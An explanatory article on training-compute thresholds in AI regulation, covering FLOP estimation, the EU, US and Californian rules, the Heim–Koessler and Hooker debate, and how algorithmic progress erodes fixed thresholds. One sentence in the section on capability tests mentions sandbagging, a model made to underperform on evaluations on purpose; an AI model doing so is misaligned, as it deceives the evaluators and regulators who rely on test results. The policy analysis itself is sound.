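# Training compute thresholds in AI regulation: can regular updating keep them useful?

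## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to an AI model or the company that develops it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train the model. The European Union and California have such thresholds in their laws on the most powerful general-purpose models, and the United States had one by presidential order from October 2023 to January 2025. The duties mostly concern disclosure and testing, such as telling a regulator that the model exists, checking it for dangerous abilities, and reporting accidents.

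The count of operations is an easily measured proxy for the harm a model could do, which is hard to measure. Supporters want regulators to use it as a first filter that is easy to apply and decides which models get closer scrutiny, leaving open which safeguards those models need. Such a filter can fail because the threshold is too high or too low, or because training methods improve until the same amount of compute produces a more capable model than it did when legislators chose the number. It can also fail if models with the same training compute differ too much in the harm they could do for any threshold to sort them. Legislators expected to revise their thresholds, but people disagree about how far revision can fix these problems.

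### Counting operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the speedometer reading. An Nvidia A100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of about 300 trillion operations per second. Running at half that speed for a week, it performs roughly 9 × 10^19 operations. At that rate, one chip would need some 2,100 years to reach 10^25.

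Developers can estimate the total in two ways, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed actually in use. An image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s comes out at about 10^23 FLOP. The other method needs only two facts about the model:

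C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction, and about four to trace the error back and correct the parameters. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

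Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American and Californian threshold of 10^26. The estimate is rough, but the European Commission tolerates an error of 30%, and an error of that size would not put Llama on the other side of either threshold.

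Developers choose N and D in advance, so they can calculate C before training starts. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) counts this among the measure's main advantages, because some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, must be in place during training.

Agreeing on which compute to count is harder. Heim recommended counting only pre-training, the long main run on a large body of data, and leaving out the fine-tuning that follows. The EU rule is much broader and generally requires developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The European Commission excludes testing, failed experiments and the compute that went into a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. Inference compute, the operations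 performed when people use the finished model, does not count either.

### From compute to risk

A compute threshold makes sense only if training compute is some indication of risk. The argument that it is has three steps, each of them imperfect. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, meaning they can do more real tasks. More capable models can do more harm, through misuse or their own unexpected behaviour.

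The link from compute to loss is the firmest, as researchers have found regular mathematical relationships between the two, known as scaling laws. But a scaling law describes a particular training method, and methods keep improving. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months.

Capabilities improve less smoothly than loss as training compute grows. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, since the answer to a sum is either right or wrong. Improvements made after pre-training further weaken the link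 between training compute and capability. Heim estimated in 2024 that fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost.

How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on who can use it, what it has access to, and how well its possible victims can defend themselves. Heim points out that a given level of capability could become less dangerous as society adapts, in which case a regulator might raise the threshold. Models below the threshold can also cause harm. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more memorised data, and that both effects appear in models far below 10^25 FLOP.

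Each step from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk adds uncertainty, so a FLOP count predicts loss best, capability less well, and risk least well.

### The American order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It set the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a separate one at 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). A company training a model above either threshold, or planning to, had to tell the federal government. It also had to report its measures to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour. The order did not require these tests, but Heim and his co-author Leonie Koessler thought that having to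 report the results would push companies to run them.

Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report, with a threshold based on speed, set at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

The order's figure of 10^26 for models was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, after consulting four other senior officials. The Secretary was then to update those conditions "as needed on a regular basis". Changing the number would not have required a vote in Congress. Revoking the order did not require one either, and President Trump did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has federal agencies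 use classified tests of cyber capabilities to select models, and developers take part voluntarily.

### The EU AI Act

The EU threshold is ten times lower and has a different legal effect. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. A model meets the legal test if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

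The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it, which may be before training begins. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

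A provider can rebut the presumption by showing, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. Arguing that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe will not succeed, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

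The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces from the Act's Annex XIII, include benchmark results, the tools the model can use and the number of its users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Act therefore allows corrections when the threshold covers too many models or too few, but only one model at a time.

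The Commission can also change the number itself by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has 10^25. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an amendment. Heim thinks hardware doesn't belong on that list, because a more efficient chip makes an operation cheaper without changing what a given number of operations can produce.

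Under the article, amendments should make the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". The European Commission likewise interprets "most advanced" as a standard that rises over time. The fixed threshold of 10^25 is therefore a proxy for a changing standard.

### California and other states

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

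Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model becomes a "frontier developer". The developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model it releases, describing the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

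The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a smaller company is exempt from them even if its model exceeds the compute threshold. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it annually. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

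Only the legislature can change California's compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions, including the revenue figure. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Heim attributes much the same advantages to training compute, so the department has some reason to keep a compute test even if it recommends a different threshold.

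New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their thresholds may still differ. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that New York's bill, the RAISE Act, had a test in dollars while SB 53 was still before the California legislature. It is therefore unsafe to assume that New York and Illinois use California's 10^26 threshold.

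### The exchange of 2024

The main arguments for and against these thresholds appeared within about four months, before SB 53 existed and while the American order was still in force. Heim published a first statement on 5 April 2024 and a joint paper with Koessler in May. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They argue that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to decide which models to watch and examine, but not to determine which safeguards a model must have.

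Hooker posted her essay on 8 July and revised it on 30 July. At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*). She concludes that compute thresholds as governments had implemented them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast.

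Within days, Heim and Koessler released a revised version that answers her; *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) dates it to 6 August. Neither side had much experience to draw on. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26 operations. They knew of only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that was officially reported above 10^25, although outside estimates also put GPT-4 and a few others above 10^25.

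Heim and Hooker both favor rules that can adapt: Heim distrusts any AI regulation that has no way to do so, and Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to each year's models. They disagree about whether compute indicates risk well enough to be used as the first filter.

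## Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler do not need compute to be a good measure of risk, only good enough for a first sorting of models. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training compute tracks risk closely enough for a threshold to set aside most harmless models.
2. Developers can measure it cheaply and before training, and outsiders can check the figure.
3. No rival measure has all of these properties.
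4. Crossing the threshold brings mainly scrutiny, and a developer can later drop precautions that prove unnecessary.

Regulators in other fields already screen this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and studies the case thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a user count is a poor measure of how harmful a platform is. Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the requirements attached to it should be.

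### Six features of compute

The most important feature is that compute tracks risk, though they say this is also the most disputed. They argue that more compute lowers a model's loss, which makes the model more capable, and that greater capability can lead to greater harm. They add that people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures do more damage. The other five features they list are practical.

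Compute is easy to measure because it is a single number that developers can calculate from a model's specifications. It is also hard to circumvent because, with a given design and training algorithm, cutting compute weakens the model, whereas a developer can lower a benchmark score without weakening the model much. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can verify it, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, Heim and Koessler estimate that the main training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

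Outside verification of training compute is possible, but so far it is little used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares several regimes, including the EU AI Act and the Biden order, and finds that all of them rely on figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to find undisclosed training runs. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, point out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so the records needed for verification exist. But these billing records don't cover developers that train on their own chips.

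The claim about circumvention depends on the training method staying fixed, but developers can change it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand an already trained model, or use unusually large amounts of compute at inference.

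### Why capability tests and risk estimates come second

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures in what they call a first-pass ranking. Five of them are shown here.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known before training | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
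| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

By these ratings, capability tests and risk estimates both track risk better than compute does. Risk estimates would be ideal, since a regulator's concern is harm. But there are few past incidents to calculate from, and a general-purpose model could cause harm in a vast number of ways, so estimators depend on expert judgement and may overlook an important scenario. Estimating risk properly for every new model would also take far too much work.

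Capability tests have different problems. Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change the result, and researchers disagree about which benchmark to use even for mathematics. A developer could choose favourable tests or make its model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the results come too late to decide how well to protect it from theft during training.

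Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a two-stage system, mainly on grounds of cost. It argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most.

This is a strong argument against testing everything in depth, but a weaker one against using ordinary benchmarks as the filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. It cites pre-training compute as an example of a proxy going wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference compute have become more important. Developers commonly publish benchmark scores when they release a model, so a regulator could apply such a definition fairly easily, but developers would then have a reason to manipulate the scores. The claim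 that no other filter matches compute is therefore most convincing for duties that must begin before or during training, such as securing the model, and less convincing for duties that begin at release, such as publishing a safety report.

### Were the numbers justified?

Hooker objects that no government explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. Cohere's policy primer does quote a reason from the European Commission, which said that the capabilities of models above 10^25 were "not yet well enough understood" and that they could pose systemic risks. That is a reason to watch the largest models, but it does not explain why the threshold should be 10^25.

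Heim and Koessler supply some of the missing reasoning. In 2024, a threshold of 10^26 lay above every officially reported model, which suited a government worried mainly about surprises from the next generation. A threshold of 10^25 also covered the largest existing models, some of which arguably showed early signs of dangerous capabilities. A threshold of 10^24 would have given a wide safety margin but covered many models that would probably be harmless. On this account, each threshold is justified by where it stood relative to the models of 2024, which does not require showing that danger begins at that level.

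The same facts look worse to Hooker, because almost no model already in use exceeded the thresholds. Governments have few technical staff, and she thinks they should say openly which future risks justify so much attention to models that do not exist yet. One answer, offered in Transformer, is to use the threshold to search for danger. Regulators would set it between the current generation of models and the next, require tests of any model that crosses it, and raise it if the tests find nothing dangerous. They could do this without knowing in advance how much compute makes a model dangerous, but they would need reliable tests.

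### How well compute predicts abilities

Hooker argues that scaling laws give little help in choosing a threshold, because they predict a model's loss and regulators need to know about specific abilities. Each data point requires training a whole model, which is expensive, so researchers often fit the curve to fewer than 100 points. Regulators also need to predict further ahead than a developer planning its next training run. Hooker grants that some abilities are easier to predict. For example, performance at writing code has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

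Later research supports her on this point. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or showed no clear pattern as models grew. Results on one test of common-sense reasoning followed a clean curve in one set of experiments and an irregular one in another.

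Prediction has improved since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 for a standard method. However, it relies partly on a model's accuracy earlier in training, so a regulator cannot use it to predict performance before a run begins.

A first filter does not have to predict which abilities a model will have, as long as the models above the threshold are generally more capable than those below it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested that relationship on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Differences in training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the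 models. Compute mattered much more for the top models, accounting for 77% of the performance of the best model in the earliest period and 88% in the latest. Compute is thus a good guide to which models will lead, but not to how the rest will rank. MMLU-Pro does not measure dangerous abilities, though, so compute's link to risk is less certain than its link to these scores.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

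Hooker also finds FLOP too poorly specified to be a fair legal test. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each input. The laws had no rule on whether to count the training of all the experts or only of those active at a given moment; she recommends counting all of them. An ensemble combines separately trained models and can perform better than any of them, but it is unclear whether to add their compute together. Many products also pass a request through several models in turn, each of which may be far below the threshold even though their total compute is above it.

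The European Commission's hardware method settles how to count training compute for mixture-of-experts models, because it counts every operation in training, whichever expert it serves. Ensembles and chains of models are harder to deal with, because the legal duties apply to individual models, but the risk may come from the combination.

Even a perfect FLOP count would treat all operations as equal, although some improve a model more than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning, using less than 10% of the original pre-training compute. With that training and more time to think, the score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%, yet the two models would have similar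 FLOP counts. Epoch AI still considers compute useful for choosing which models to scrutinize, because it expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute.

### The biology threshold

Hooker's most concrete example is the American biology threshold of 10^23. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, and many others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Hooker writes that these models did not appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones, so the threshold may have been too low. Developers could also avoid it easily by keeping biological data below half of the training set, because the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, would then apply instead.

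Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all, since researchers know less about scaling laws there and data quality matters more. Specialised biological tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many developers could cross any useful threshold. The example is good evidence against the biology threshold but weaker evidence against the general one. A first filter will always catch some harmless models, and in this case their developers only had to report to the government.

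### The reply to Hooker

In their revised paper, Heim and Koessler accept that Hooker raises relevant challenges, but say that she overlooks what thresholds are for and describes existing laws inaccurately. She judges compute as a measure of risk, while they want to use it only to select models for closer examination. The European law partly supports their view, since it lets a provider contest its classification.

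The two papers agree on more than this exchange suggests. Both hold that fixed thresholds will become outdated and that compute alone should not decide which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and cite Hooker in support. Other researchers disagree about whether to use compute alone even as a first filter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found a clear lack of consensus, with some authors supporting compute thresholds, some rejecting them, and others accepting them only in combination with measures closer to risk.

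### Two kinds of error

The reply to Hooker works well for harmless models above the threshold, because further tests can show that they are harmless and the developer can then drop its precautions. Until then, the developer bears a burden that was small under the Biden order and is larger in the EU. Heim and Koessler hoped that the detailed European rules would make the required safeguards depend on test results.

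The burden is still politically contested. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because its costs could fall on smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

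A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, because it never reaches the second stage. Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold covers 80% of dangerous models and that the tests detect 90% of those. The system then finds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise this only to 80%. To find more, regulators must lower the threshold or add another way for models to qualify for testing, and a lower threshold soon covers many models. When Pistillo and colleagues wrote, more than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP.

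After allowing for the developer and the release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much performance from their compute as models at the 10th percentile would get from 41 times more. An efficient model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^25, but only the inefficient model would be above the European threshold. This variation in efficiency is small compared with the range of compute in their sample, where models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. A threshold can therefore separate very large models from very small ones, but it is a poor guide to the relative capability of models within about a factor of ten of it on either side.

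Thresholds also give developers more reason to limit compute, which is already a cost they want to cut, as Dean Ball observes in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He would stop using thresholds to trigger regulation of models, though he accepts that reporting requirements for the largest training runs could remain.

Some dangerous models are far too small for any general threshold to catch. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to search for the most toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Heim and Koessler would leave many risks to rules that do not depend on compute, including rules for particular uses of AI, duties on all general-purpose models, and ordinary civil and criminal law.

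The European Commission can designate individual general-purpose models that fall below the threshold. But someone must first notice the model, and its provider has no duty to announce that it may be dangerous. In California, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is exempt from the frontier duties, however capable it is.

How much these misses matter depends on the purpose of the filter. Transformer says the filter should give early warning of dangerous abilities that no model yet has, and expects them to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. For that purpose, a threshold near the compute used in the largest training runs is sensible. If the aim is to oversee every model with a given dangerous ability, the same threshold stops working once developers can produce that ability with less compute.

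## How better algorithms change what a threshold catches

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. The models that stay below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year, even if nobody is trying to avoid regulation. Let e be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year (here only a label, not the mathematical constant). If a capability needs C₀ now, then after t years it needs:

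C = C₀ / e^t

With e = 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. A model whose training compute barely exceeds the European threshold could then do what once required exceeding the Californian one. The compute needed falls tenfold in about 2.1 years at this rate, and in one year with e = 10.

Drift is a general change in what a threshold catches as algorithms improve. Researchers also describe it using effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. For example, a model trained using 2 × 10^25 operations, with methods nine times as efficient as earlier ones, has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

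The formula assumes that e stays constant over time and is the same for every developer and model size. None of these assumptions is quite true, and researchers disagree about the value of e.

### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate, from 2024, is in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which summarises a study of 231 language models. The study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor e of about 2.8 each year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months puts e between 1.8 and 5.3. The data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training.

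Several later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They estimated how much extra compute raises the score from three families of Llama models, each trained by a single method at several sizes, and attributed the improvement that compute could not explain to better algorithms. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of about 6 a year among the most capable models and 9 among the most efficient. The Llama comparison is the weak point, because one family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20. The overall range is 1 to 50.

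The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures. It tracks the least compute with which any model has reached a given score, and finds that this minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, with post-training included. The method measures how little compute developers need to match an existing capability. It gives a high figure whenever the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed, because an ordinary model a few months later then looks like a great advance.

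A low estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular inventions by training small models with and without them. They could account for a 3,360-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold improvement found in the 2024 study. Most of the improvement they identified came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, on which today's language models are based, and from later correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training data.

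Both changes help more as training runs grow. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Some of the apparently steady progress from new inventions may therefore be the growing benefit of an old one as developers use more compute. If so, efficiency improves faster for large models than for small ones, and the drift formula exaggerates how quickly developers with little compute will be able to reach a dangerous capability. But the evidence relies on a long extrapolation. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues projected the results to about 10^22, a thousandth of the European threshold.

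Part of the disagreement is about what to count as an algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, argues that, apart from the Transformer itself, core training algorithms have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018. One of its examples is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 at a 600th of the training cost. The essay roughly divides this saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the hardware and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year.

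Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better model designs separately. They trained small models on combinations of designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of new designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

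Saving compute through a better design affects a compute threshold in the same way as saving it through a cleaner dataset, so the relevant estimates are the broad ones, which include data and post-training. These are also the least certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the literature in February 2026 and found error bars ranging from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold saving a year, largely because developers often keep their training compute secret. Its best guess, including post-training, is a 10-fold saving a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

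| Estimate | Factor per year | Compute needed two years later for what took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

After two years, training a model with the same capability would still take more compute than the European threshold on the two lowest estimates, but only a tenth of the threshold on Epoch AI's best guess.

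### Small models and low-compute models

Hooker found the same trend on a public leaderboard of open models, where the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average score of 38.59% to 77.15% within two years. Some small models also beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters.

Compute thresholds are set in operations, and a small model can use a great many of them if its developer trains it on enough text. If Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Falcon on 3.5 trillion and BLOOM on 0.37 trillion, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama-3 8B, 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon and 3.9 × 10^23 for BLOOM.

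Llama-3 8B therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, a gain in efficiency much smaller than the 22-fold difference in parameters suggests. It used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, so a model with 8 billion parameters could beat BLOOM just because it had more training. The leaderboard scores also mix the effects of better efficiency and more training. They show that a threshold based on parameters would have aged badly, but we cannot use them to measure how fast a threshold based on compute does.

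### Training after the main run

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. Scaling laws describe pre-training, so nobody knew how to relate other compute to performance. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14%, except for one small robotics model. Finally, many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would require a new measurement each time.

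The argument from size did not hold for long. Developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, this stage used a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that starts at 10% of pre-training compute would catch up in roughly four to seven months. Such growth has to slow down, but only once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of total training compute.

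Heim and Koessler's practical objection still holds for the many small adjustments that other companies make to a finished model. It is weaker for a developer's own reinforcement learning, which the developer plans and pays for like any other large training run. The EU and California both count this compute, which is the better choice now that there are reasoning models.

Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning solves only part of the problem, because reinforcement learning can add far more capability per operation than pre-training, as it did with o1. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models need much more computing when people use them. If a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same number for reinforcement learning, the total of 8 × 10^25 is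 below California's threshold. Yet by that estimate, the model would perform like an older one trained with 4 × 10^26.

Measuring pre-training more precisely doesn't help either. Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The two had roughly the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, worries that limits on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

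Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore be far more capable than you would expect from its official compute total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

### Was the change gradual?

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Capabilities have since improved less evenly. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, the month Heim published his first statement. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

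Another acceleration may have occurred in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The models' loss on a fixed set of code fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this doesn't measure e. If better methods caused the faster fall, the threshold lost much of its meaning within months, but if more compute caused it, the link that Heim and Koessler rely on is intact.

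### Compute spent after release

Training thresholds ignore inference compute, which can also make a model more capable. A user can have a model write many answers and pick the best, let it reason for longer, or give it whole books to read with the question. Hooker notes that access to current information matters particularly for biological and cyber risks. Software around the model has a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's model a much better programmer with no further training by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

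A model can become more capable after training ends, even though its training compute stays the same. Better tools or more inference compute can bring a model that was harmless at release closer to a dangerous capability. Including inference compute in the total would be difficult because it depends on how much each user uses.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have had to estimate it. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, these included models that advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected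 that progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. Days earlier, David Sacks had estimated that the leading models used roughly 10^27 operations.

This is strong evidence that a model can be among the world's most capable and still fall below California's threshold. McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and Anthropic has supported a lower threshold since June.

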